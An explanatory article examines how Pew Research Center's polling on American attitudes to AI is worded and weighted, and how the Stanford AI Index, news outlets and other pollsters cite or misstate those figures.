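# How Pew Research Center's AI polling figures are cited in policy debates

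## What does Pew ask about AI, and which answers are quoted most?

Pew Research Center is a polling and research organisation in Washington, DC. It has asked US adults about artificial intelligence (AI) every year since 2021, and people on several sides of the debate over AI policy use the results. Members of Congress, journalists, groups that campaign for regulation and Stanford University's yearly AI Index all quote them. Most of what they quote comes from the answers to about half a dozen questions.

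Pew Research Center describes itself as nonprofit, nonpartisan and nonadvocacy. It makes no policy recommendations and does no work for hire, unlike pollsters who sell surveys to clients. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its primary funder according to the Center's *Our Funding*. The Trusts' money comes from seven funds that the children of Joseph N. Pew, founder of the Sun Oil Company, set up between 1948 and 1979.

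### The American Trends Panel

Most of Pew's AI figures come from the American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. People can't volunteer for the panel. Pew writes to a random sample of home addresses from the US Postal Service's master list and asks the adult in each household with the next birthday to complete a survey, which ends with an invitation to join (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel*). Many surveys go to only part of the panel. Members answer online or by telephone, in English or Spanish, and Pew pays them a small sum for each survey.

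Pew uses a probability panel, picking addresses at random so that statisticians can calculate how far a sample is likely to differ from the population by chance alone. But people can decline to take part. For its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 12% of those approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of the people invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of those who joined were still active when the survey began, and 87% of the panellists sampled completed it. Multiplied together, these shares give a cumulative response rate of 3%.

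Pew makes up for the losses by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on age, education, race, party, religion, internet use, voting in 2024 and several other traits. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. If people who distrust technology refuse surveys more often than others of the same age, education and party, the published figure will understate distrust, and the margin of error will not account for this bias.

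An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, often through an advertisement or a website that rewards survey-taking. Pollsters weight these samples too. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared the two methods using interviews with 29,937 adults in 2021, from three probability panels (including Pew's own) and three opt-in samples. The researchers checked the answers against 28 benchmarks, such as federal survey data and official vote counts. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The gap was wider among adults under 30, at 3.6 points versus 11.2. Much of the opt-in error apparently came from "bogus respondents", who say yes to almost anything.

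Pew has a stake in that result, but researchers elsewhere reached the same ranking. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* compared samples on 40 benchmark variables and found probability samples the most accurate and opt-in internet panels the least. Still, all three probability panels in Pew's study overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because politically engaged people are more willing to join. Benchmarks exist only for matters of fact, so nobody can check figures on attitudes, such as how many Americans worry about AI, in the same way.

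Pew publishes a topline with its surveys, which gives the exact wording of the questions, the share of people who chose each answer (including "not sure"), and the base, the group from which each percentage is calculated. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* reports that in August 2024, 47% of those asked had used an AI chatbot, but Pew had asked only people who had heard of chatbots. The share among all adults was 33%, so quoting 47% as the share of "Americans" overstates chatbot use by 14 points.

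### Concerned or excited?

Pew's best-known AI question is about feelings. "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI)", it begins, "in daily life makes you feel…", and respondents choose among "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" and "equally concerned and excited". Pew swaps the order of the two one-sided answers at random and always puts the balanced one last. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, the topline for June 2026, has the whole series:

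| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The question measures whether concern outweighs excitement, not how strong either feeling is. Someone with one mild worry and no enthusiasm counts as "more concerned", as does someone who is extremely worried about AI. Pew also offers no "not sure" option, so some undecided people probably choose "equally both". That middle group is large enough for the same results to support opposite headlines. In 2026, 89% felt at least as much concern as excitement, and 46% felt at least as much excitement as concern.

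Over the whole series the "more concerned" share rose by 15 points, and 14 of them came in the seven and a half months between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. Pew notes in a footnote to the topline that the 2021 question was worded differently. That year it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that such programs learn tasks people typically do, like recognising speech or pictures. The share went from 37% to 38% when the wording changed, so the change either made little difference or hid a small shift in opinion. It cannot explain the later jump, because Pew used the same words in December 2022 and in 2023. Telephone interviews cannot explain the jump either, because they began only in 2024.

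ChatGPT's public release in late 2022 fits the timing. The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 33% between the two surveys. But that share then reached 48% by February 2026 while concern stayed between 50% and 52%, so growing familiarity alone does not explain much. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Park and McClain (2026) put the series under the heading "Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time". Concern is higher at the end of the series than at the start, but it did not rise steadily. Park and McClain report a continuing rise only among young adults.

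What about the latest step, from 50% to 52%? Pew gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the 3,488 adults of June 2026. Leaving aside the problem of people who refuse, this means that about 95 in 100 samples drawn the same way would land within 1.8 points of the true figure. The 2025 sample was larger, a little over 5,000 adults, and its margin is about 1.6 points. The margin on the difference between the two surveys comes from squaring both margins, adding the squares and taking the root:

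√(1.6² + 1.8²) = √(2.56 + 3.24) ≈ 2.4 points

A two-point rise is smaller than the 2.4-point margin, so it may be chance. Rounding adds uncertainty, since the unrounded results behind 50% and 52% could be anywhere from about one to three points apart. The formula treats the two samples as independent, but both come from the same panel and some people may have answered both surveys. Such overlap would normally narrow the margin a little. The 2023 jump was nearly six times the margin, which is too large to attribute to chance.

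### The other headline figures

Five more results are often quoted. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the three from February 2026. The figure on jobs comes from the June 2026 survey, and the one on regulation from August 2024.

| Answer | Survey | Adults | Other answers | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly: 63% | February 2026 | 5,119 | About the right pace 19%, too slowly 2% | 16% |
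| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively: 67% | February 2026 | 5,119 | Some 20%, more than that 5% | 7% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly: 59% | February 2026 | 5,119 | Some 25%, more than that 8% | 6% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over 20 years: 71% | June 2026 | 3,488 | Not much difference 10%, more jobs 5% | 14% |
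| More concerned that government will not go far enough in regulating AI: 58% | August 2024 | 5,410 | Too far 21% | 21% |

The regulation result bears most directly on policy. Pew asked people, "thinking about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States", whether they were more concerned that the government would "go too far regulating its use" or "not go far enough regulating its use". Most (58%) chose "not go far enough", and one in five was not sure. The 58% would still be a majority if everyone who was unsure had picked "too far". Excluding them raises the 58% to 73%, though nobody's opinion has changed. The survey also predates the 2024 presidential election, so respondents were worrying about what a different administration might do.

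Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI "effectively", which is easy to misread as asking whether the government should act. Someone who wants strict rules but expects Congress to botch them can answer "none", and so can someone who thinks all such rules are futile. The government figure rose from 62% in 2024, by more than the margin of error for the change, though Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. The figure for companies stayed at 59%.

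The jobs figure has also risen from 64% in 2024, a larger increase than chance would explain. It measures what people expect for the country over two decades, but not how many jobs they expect to disappear or whether they fear for their own. The answers also depend heavily on the occupation. In 2024, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers and 28% for doctors.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI, that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer because AI is not at the front of most people's minds. She compared people who choose it to undecided voters, whose views may shift with events and news coverage.

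### The expert survey

In April 2025 Pew published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of AI experts alongside one of the public. To build the expert sample, the researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences held in 2023 or 2024, on subjects from technical research to business, policy and ethics, and looked up email addresses for those who lived in the United States. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 people confirmed that they lived there and worked on AI or something related, and completed the questionnaire.

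Pew could not weight the AI experts' answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole field. As McClain and colleagues state, the results therefore represent only the experts who responded. The topline nonetheless lists a margin of error of 3.1 points. That figure comes from the textbook formula for a simple random sample of this size and does not cover differences between the experts who responded and the field.

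The results depend a good deal on the mix of respondents. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that roughly three in four respondents were men. It would have been about 50% with equal numbers of men and women. Answers also varied by employer, with 60% of experts at universities having little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, against 39% of those in private business. Pew could not report separate results for Black or Hispanic experts, or for those in government or at nonprofits, because too few answered. Yam also pointed out that the experts earn their living in the field they were judging, and that those who thought AI harmful might have left.

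The experts were much more hopeful than the public on most subjects, but their views on regulation were close to the public's. Among the experts, 56% worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating AI, 28% worried more that it would go too far, and 16% were not sure.

### Laws and trade-offs

Pew did not ask in any of these questions which law people want. A respondent who fears that government will not go far enough might have in mind mandatory safety tests, a ban on deepfakes, stronger privacy rules or nothing definite. The questions are broad partly by design. Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew keeps its questions for the general public at "a broad attitudinal level" and avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias", which many respondents would not know.

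Pew has sometimes asked about specific uses of AI, and the answers can differ considerably from those about AI in general. In a 2021 survey question about police use of facial recognition, 47% worried more that regulation would go too far and 51% that it would not go far enough. That split is much closer than the 58% to 21% on AI in general, although the surveys were three years apart and nearly everyone in the earlier one chose one of the two answers. More recently, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reported that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and that many wanted human oversight. A legislator could draft a rule from those findings, but a question about comfort doesn't measure support for a law.

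Pew also did not ask whether people would accept slower medical research, more expensive products or a smaller American lead over China in return for tighter rules. Its closest question, from June 2026, was how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI; 43% said extremely or very important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important (Pew Research Center, 2026). The result doesn't show how much regulation the 43% would give up to stay ahead, and a person can want the United States to lead and still think the whole field is moving too fast.

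## What happens to Pew's figures in the Stanford AI Index and in the news?

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI. The 2026 edition, published in April, has a chapter on public opinion that combines polls by Pew, Ipsos and several other organisations. The chapter opens with ten highlights, three of which use Pew's results. These highlights report Pew's percentages correctly but sometimes misdescribe the questions, and news coverage of the Index added further mistakes.

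### "On jobs alone"

The fifth highlight of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap between AI experts and the US public "on jobs alone" at 50 percentage points, with 73% of experts positive and 23% of the public. The figures come from two Pew surveys, reported by McClain and colleagues, that asked what impact AI would have over the next 20 years on "how people do their jobs". Most readers of the highlight would take it to be about whether AI will create or destroy jobs, but a nurse who expects AI to take over the paperwork could answer "positive" and still expect hospitals to hire fewer nurses.

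Pew asked about the number of jobs separately. On that question 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected fewer, a gap of 25 points, and just 19% of experts expected more. Some experts must have been positive about how people will work while also expecting fewer jobs. The 73% and the 39% add up to 112%, so at least 12% of experts gave both answers. (That minimum is approximate, because Pew put the first question to only half of the experts.)

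Stanford HAI used Pew's fuller wording in the body of the chapter and included the 64% and 39% figures in the sixth highlight. But anyone who quotes the fifth highlight alone as a finding about employment reports a gap twice as large as the 25 points between those figures.

In the sixth highlight, the sentence that gives Pew's figures for experts also includes a forecast that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, will assist 80% of US work hours by 2030. But that forecast comes from different experts, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys. The 80% also looks like a misprint, since the body of the chapter gives the panel's median forecast for 2030 as 18%.

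### "Nearly everything"

The fifth highlight begins with a broader claim, that the two groups "disagree on nearly everything" about the future of AI. The only exceptions it lists are elections and personal relationships, where it says both expect harm. Pew asked both groups about AI's impact on ten areas of American life. The table orders these areas by the gap between the two groups' "positive" shares. Most of the negative shares are sums of rounded figures from the topline, so they may be off by a point.

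| Area | Experts: positive | Experts: negative | Public: positive | Public: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 9% | 23% | 36% |
| The economy | 69% | 9% | 21% | 31% |
| Medical care | 84% | 4% | 44% | 19% |
| School education | 61% | 20% | 24% | 34% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 28% | 20% | 39% |
| The environment | 36% | 38% | 20% | 25% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 43% | 7% | 47% |
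| Criminal justice | 32% | 31% | 19% | 32% |
| The news people get | 18% | 56% | 10% | 51% |
| Elections | 11% | 61% | 9% | 50% |

Experts were more positive in all ten areas, which supports the milder statement in the body of the chapter that they are more optimistic on nearly every topic. But both groups leaned positive on medical care and negative on elections, news and personal relationships. They clearly leaned in opposite directions on only four subjects: how people do their jobs, the economy, schools and the arts. The highlight's list of exceptions is also odd, because it omits news, which majorities of both groups expected AI to harm, but includes personal relationships, where neither group had a majority expecting harm.

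The claim became stronger in news coverage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026), a news article on the Index, says that expert opinion and public sentiment "point in opposite directions" on nearly every dimension. It also notes that "only 44%" of the public agreed with experts about the benefits for medical care. But that group was more than twice as large as the group that expected harm, and most of the others expected good and bad equally or weren't sure.

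McClain and colleagues summed up their results differently, as "both deep divides and common ground". They found common ground on two points that matter for policy. Majorities of both groups (57% of experts and 55% of the public) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more about too little regulation than too much. The groups also shared some specific concerns. In both, 55% were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI, and 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it.

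Stanford HAI's chapter includes none of these comparisons. Its part on American attitudes to regulation uses figures from another organisation's survey of the public in all 50 states, which has no expert sample. A legislator who read only the highlights could easily conclude that experts would oppose the stricter rules many voters seem to want, a conclusion Pew's results don't support.

The agreement between experts and the public also has limits. A larger share of experts than of the public feared too much regulation (28% against 21%). Experts were also twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they already had (38% against 19%), while a quarter of the public didn't know how much control they wanted. The expert results represent only the conference authors and presenters who replied.

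### One comparison from two questions

The Next Web also set side by side two Pew figures from different questions. Only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, a gap of 46 points. Pew had asked both groups both questions, and the gap on each was smaller. In the 2024 surveys, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, a gap of 36 points, and 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected a positive impact on the country, a gap of 39 points.

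So the mismatch adds seven to ten points to a difference that is already large, and the article's general point survives. Still, the two questions are not interchangeable, because the first has a middle answer that many people use. The same share of experts and of the public, 38%, felt equally concerned and excited. A person in that group may well expect AI to be good for the country overall, and some experts evidently did, since more of them expected a positive impact than felt mainly excited. (Anyone who checks the 17% in Pew's topline will find 4% "very positive" and 12% "somewhat positive". The missing point is due to rounding.)

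The article also misdates the numbers. It attributes the 10% to a Pew study "published last month" and describes the experts as participants in "the same report". The March publication was evidently Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026), a round-up of 13 findings from five years of surveys. Its 10% dates from June 2025, and its figures on medical care and on how people do their jobs date from August 2024. The experts' 56% was collected between August and October 2024. When the article appeared, the 10% was ten months old and the 56% was about a year and a half old.

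The dates made little difference here because the share of the public who were "more excited" fell only from 11% to 10% between the two surveys. They would matter more for a figure that had changed, such as the share expecting fewer jobs. Pew gives the survey date beside most of the results in its round-up, so the dates were easy to find. The Next Web was more careful than the Index's highlight on one point, because it described the 73% and 23% as views on how people do their jobs.

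### Do 31% or 44% of Americans trust the US to regulate AI?

According to the Index's eighth highlight, 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. These figures come from a survey of 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos. Some 20 pages later, the chapter cites a Pew survey in which 44% of Americans trust the government to regulate AI effectively and 47% do not. The Next Web repeated Ipsos's 31% and left out Pew's figure.

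The two surveys ran at about the same time, so news events cannot explain the 13-point difference. Ipsos ran its poll from 21 March to 4 April 2025. The Next Web (2026) dates the Pew question to March 2025, and the news site IT-Online lists a Pew survey of 3,605 US adults from 24 to 30 March.

The wording is a likelier cause. Ipsos's question, as Stanford HAI paraphrases it, is about people's government regulating responsibly. Pew's is about regulating effectively, and *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes the results as trust in people's "own country". Some Americans who distrust Washington may have been thinking of the states or the courts when they answered Pew. Pew's 44% also combines people with "a lot of" trust and those with "some", going by the answer options in Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

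Pew's other question on the subject, about confidence in "the U.S. government", helps to narrow this down.

| Survey | Who would regulate | How | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | The US government | Effectively | 29% have at least some confidence |
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | Their government | Responsibly | 31% trust it |
| Pew, March 2025 | The United States | Effectively | 44% have at least some trust |
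| Pew, February 2026 | The US government | Effectively | 25% have at least some confidence |

When Pew's question named the government, its results were slightly below Ipsos's. This makes it unlikely that Pew's respondents are simply more trusting than Ipsos's, and suggests that "government" and "country" get different answers. The comparison is imperfect because Pew also changed "trust" to "confidence", offered more answers (including "not sure") and asked at different times.

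Stanford HAI describes Pew's 44% as trust in "the government's ability" to regulate, which hides how Pew's question differed from the one behind the 31% figure. Either figure is usable if the question's wording is quoted with it. The 31% fits a claim about the federal government better, and it is consistent with the result of Pew's own confidence question. The claim that the United States ranks last holds only for the countries and the question in the Ipsos survey.

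Both organisations put Americans below the international norm. The US figure is 23 points below Ipsos's average and 11 points below the 55% that Axios gives for trust in one's own country across Pew's 25 countries. Axios presents such numbers as shares of "people", writing for instance that 48% of people have little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), that 48% is a median, the middle value when the countries are ranked, so a small country counts as much as a large one. Stanford HAI kept the word "median" when it quoted the same survey.

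Trust in the government to regulate AI also seems to depend on which party is in power. In August 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do so. The questions differ, but a reversal this large suggests that many people were judging the administration, so any single figure for "Americans" can go out of date when a different party wins the White House.

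### The missing base of 2023

In August 2023, Governing (2023), a publication on state and local government, reported that 67% of "respondents" to a new Pew survey were concerned that regulation of "Generative AI" would not go far enough. But Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023) reports that figure as a share of adults who had heard of ChatGPT, and the question was about regulating chatbot use.

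About a quarter of adults never got the question about this worry, because Pew asked it only of people who had heard of ChatGPT. Pew reported that 24% of those people had used ChatGPT, and that these users made up 18% of all adults. Dividing 18 by 24 shows that about 75% of adults had heard of it. The topline from Pew Research Center (2023) fits this estimate. Pew asked half its sample of 5,057 about use, and 1,895 people in that half, or 75%, had heard of ChatGPT. Two-thirds of those who had heard of it expressed the worry, which is about 50% of all adults.

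Set beside the 58% of August 2024, Governing's 67% looks like evidence that support for regulation fell by nine points in a year. It isn't. The 2024 survey put the question to all adults and asked about AI in general. It also offered "not sure", which 21% chose. In 2023 the two main answers add up to 98%, so Pew apparently offered no such option. The direction of the change depends on how one tries to correct for this:

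- As published, the share goes from 67% to 58%.
- As a share of all adults, including those Pew didn't ask in 2023, it goes from about 50% to 58%.
- As a share of those who picked a side, it goes from 68% to 73%.

The last two calculations don't establish a rise either, because people who had heard of ChatGPT in 2023 were not typical of the population, and chatbots are only one kind of AI.

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT’s Reach Limited Among U.S. Adults, Pew Research Shows* (2023) reports the same result twice. A bullet point at the top says 67% want "more government regulation of chatbots", without saying which group this describes. Further down, the article identifies the group and describes the question correctly, but gives the figure as 66%. Pew had asked whether people worried more that government would do too little or too much to regulate chatbots, though many who worry it will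 do too little probably do want more regulation.

Pew also got the base wrong in its chart on chatbot regulation, which originally described the respondents as employed adults. Pew published a correction in October 2023, almost two months after the post came out.

### Matching question to question

Accurate reports of the gap between experts and the public compare both groups' answers to the same question. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, did this in a post about an interview on Pew's findings, where he wrote that 56% of the public and 25% of experts were highly concerned about AI leading to job loss. Both numbers match Pew's report and come from the 2024 surveys, and "highly" is Pew's own shorthand for "extremely" or "very". The post also correctly gives the figures on trusting AI with important decisions, 13% of the public and 51% of experts, but it omits a qualification.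 Pew asked whether AI would ever reach a point where people would trust it with such decisions, so the 51% is a prediction about future systems and does not mean that half of these experts would trust today's.

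## Do Gallup, YouGov, the AI Policy Institute and other pollsters find the same?

Many other organisations poll Americans about AI, including Gallup, YouGov, universities, news outlets and groups that campaign on the subject. Nearly all find more worry than enthusiasm, and more support for stricter rules than for looser ones. But the majorities vary widely in size, and two pollsters can publish almost the same percentage after measuring different things.

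### Is AI moving too fast?

Two other polls came close to Pew's February 2026 finding that 63% of respondents thought AI was developing "too quickly". YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll for The Economist, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

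| Pollster | Sponsor | Date | Sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | Pew | 17–23 February 2026 | Probability panel, 5,119 adults | AI is "advancing" too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov | The Economist | 29 May – 1 June 2026 | Opt-in panel, 1,604 adult citizens | Much the same as Pew's | 65% too quickly, 22% right pace, 1% too slowly |
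| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders) | AP and NORC | Published 8 October 2026 | Probability panel | AI is "developing" too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so it apparently offered no "not sure" option, which 16% chose in Pew's survey. Among people who picked one of Pew's three other answers, the share saying "too quickly" was

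63 ÷ (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

The same calculation gives 74% for YouGov and 65% for AP-NORC. Opinion may have softened between February and October. Or perhaps opinion didn't change, and undecided people mostly say "about right" or "too slow" when a poll has no "not sure" option. The percentages fit both explanations, so the match between 63% and 64% is not good evidence that opinion stayed the same.

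YouGov's results also varied with the wording. Three weeks before the poll that found 65%, it had asked what it calls a "similar question" and got 71%. If the two polls were about the same size, chance alone would seldom produce a six-point gap.

The three pollsters agree less about party differences. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a fuller version of the AP story, puts the figures at about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans. By October, the midterm elections were near and President Trump had spoken against slowing AI down, which may have widened the gap.

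### Too much regulation or too little?

In August 2024, Pew asked whether government would go too far or not far enough. A year later, the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), an academic project that surveys all 50 states, asked almost the same question. Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) reports a sample of nearly 21,000 people for that survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania instead asked what people thought of the government's record so far, and reports the answers in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

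| Pollster | Sponsor | Date | Sample | Wording | Too little | Too much | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center's *Science and Internet Topline* | Pew | August 2024 | Probability panel, 5,410 | Government "will" not go far enough, or go too far | 58% | 21% | Not sure 21% |
| CHIP50 (Stanford HAI) | CHIP50 | 2025 | Online, nearly 21,000 | Federal regulation will not go far enough, or go too far | 41% | 27% | Not sure 33% |
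| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Annenberg | February–March 2026 | Probability panel, 1,330 | Government "has done" too little, too much or about the right amount | 65% | 8% | About right 26%, not sure 1% |

Part of the 17-point gap between Pew and CHIP50 exists because more people were undecided in CHIP50's survey. Of those who took a side, 73% in Pew's survey and 60% in CHIP50's feared too little regulation. If only 21% had been unsure in CHIP50's survey, as in Pew's, and the rest had split the same way, its figure would have been about 48%, still ten points below Pew's. The remaining gap may be because Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden between the surveys, so people were judging a different government, and because the two organisations recruit respondents differently.

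The questions behind Annenberg's 65% and Pew's 58% divide people differently, so the higher figure isn't necessarily a stronger version of the same finding. Someone who is content with today's light rules but fears stricter ones would probably tell Pew that government will "go too far" and tell Annenberg that it has done "about the right amount". This would help explain why so few of Annenberg's respondents chose "too much". A person could also think the government has done too little so far and expect it to go too far later.

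RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* says that 58% in Pew's survey thought the government had "not gone far enough", but those respondents were expressing a worry about what the government would do in the future.

Almost nobody was unsure about the government's record in Annenberg's survey, but 33% of the same respondents were unsure whether Washington or the states should take the lead on regulation. Many people evidently have a view on whether there should be more regulation without having one on how to arrange it. (Another 52% of all respondents chose the federal government and 15% the states.)

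In June and July 2026, Annenberg repeated the question about the government's record, mostly with the same people, and the share answering "too little" rose to 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so the increase may be due to chance.

### What a middle answer does

Gallup and Bentley University ask each year whether AI does more harm than good. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said more harm, 9% more good and 52% equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives and reported no "equal" answer. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good.

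Quinnipiac found a larger share of people expecting harm than Gallup did, but Gallup found four people who see more harm for every one who sees more good, while Quinnipiac found fewer than two. Gallup's middle answer draws people from both sides, and it seems to have drawn proportionally more of the optimists. Some of the difference may also come from the subject, since Gallup asks about society and Quinnipiac asked about daily life.

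Gallup's results also changed more over time than Pew's. The "more harm" share was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, while Pew's "more concerned" share stayed between 50% and 52% over the same years. A writer could truthfully report a sharp turn against AI in 2026 by quoting only Gallup, or no change by quoting only Pew. People may have seen more benefit in AI for a while without becoming less uneasy about it.

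The polls differ most on how people expect AI to affect them personally. When TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, asked how optimistic people were that AI tools would have a positive impact on their lives, 58% said they were very or somewhat optimistic (TechNet, 2025). YouGov's poll for The Economist found that 37% expected a positive effect on themselves and 35% a negative one. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 23% expected a positive effect, 31% a negative one and 27% equal positive and negative effects, while 19% were not sure.

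TechNet's question mentions only a positive impact and has no middle answer, so a person with mild hopes and serious fears could easily say "somewhat optimistic". It also asks about "AI tools", which suggests a chatbot more than a force that changes the economy. The 58% may be accurate, but it doesn't measure the share of Americans who expect to gain from AI on balance.

### Safety or speed?

In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, Gallup asked people what they would give up for tighter AI rules, which Pew has not done. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% wanted the government to keep its AI safety and data security rules, even if that meant slower development. Another 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were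 unsure. Majorities of both parties chose to keep the rules (88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans).

The question's wording probably increased support for the rules. Gallup asked about "maintaining" them, so people who oppose any new law could still choose that option. It also tied AI safety to data security, which few people would want to weaken. It did not specify which rules it meant or how much slower development would be. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% chose the rules, at least 59% of respondents must have wanted both the rules and the lead.

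In a poll that Stanford HAI reproduces, Ipsos and Google asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or to use regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Americans chose innovation by 53% to 44%. Gallup's question set safety against speed, but this one linked innovation to advances in medicine and regulation to protecting industries.

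Both results can be right. Many Americans seem willing to accept slower AI development for safety, but less willing to forgo medical advances to protect existing businesses. An advocate who quotes either poll as the public's view of "regulation versus innovation" omits the part of the question that decided the result.

Competition with China does not seem to reverse the preference for safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research polled in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. AP-NORC asked about each priority separately. About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

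Gallup and SCSP surveyed 3,152 adults again in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust in AI was low and had barely changed, while optimism about its effects on jobs, productivity and the economy had fallen.

### The AI Policy Institute's questions

The AI Policy Institute is a nonprofit that favours government oversight of the most powerful AI systems and regularly polls voters on it. According to its website, its founder and head, Daniel Colson, also founded and runs the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on the subject. The institute calls its research independent, but unlike Pew and Gallup, it has a stake in the answers.

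In June 2026 the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) sets out its conclusions, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has the full questions. Four of them show how much the format matters:

| Question | Argument against the rule | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | None | 86% | 6% | 9% |
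| "Regulatory guardrails" or "No regulation" | None | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" | Too much government influence over companies, slower American development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence, slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% | 19% |

Support was lower when the institute included an argument against the proposal. The proposals differ too, so the table does not isolate the effect of the arguments. But agree-or-disagree questions like the one about the off switch are known to attract agreement. Another of the institute's statements asserts "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and calls on Congress to address it. The 84% who agreed may have believed that the risk exists, that Congress should act, or both.

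The institute defends its design by saying that it mostly made people choose between policies and set each option against its "strongest objection". That fairly describes the question on safety testing, which includes arguments from supporters and critics, but not the question behind the 78%. That question describes guardrails that would prevent people from using AI "to create bioweapons", without mentioning any drawbacks. It also mentions no benefits of the "no regulation" option, such as faster innovation or lower prices.

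Forcing a choice can also hide agreement. The institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When Gallup let people choose more than one answer to a similar question, 54% wanted the government to make rules and 53% wanted companies to work out shared ones.

The alternative offered affected support for a ban on more powerful AI more than it affected support for other policies. A temporary ban was chosen by 63% of the institute's respondents when the only other choice was no regulation, but by 21% when the other choice was guardrails. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, reports that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that such systems are safe. That share is close to the 63%, and many of the pause's supporters might well prefer guardrails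 if a pollster offered them.

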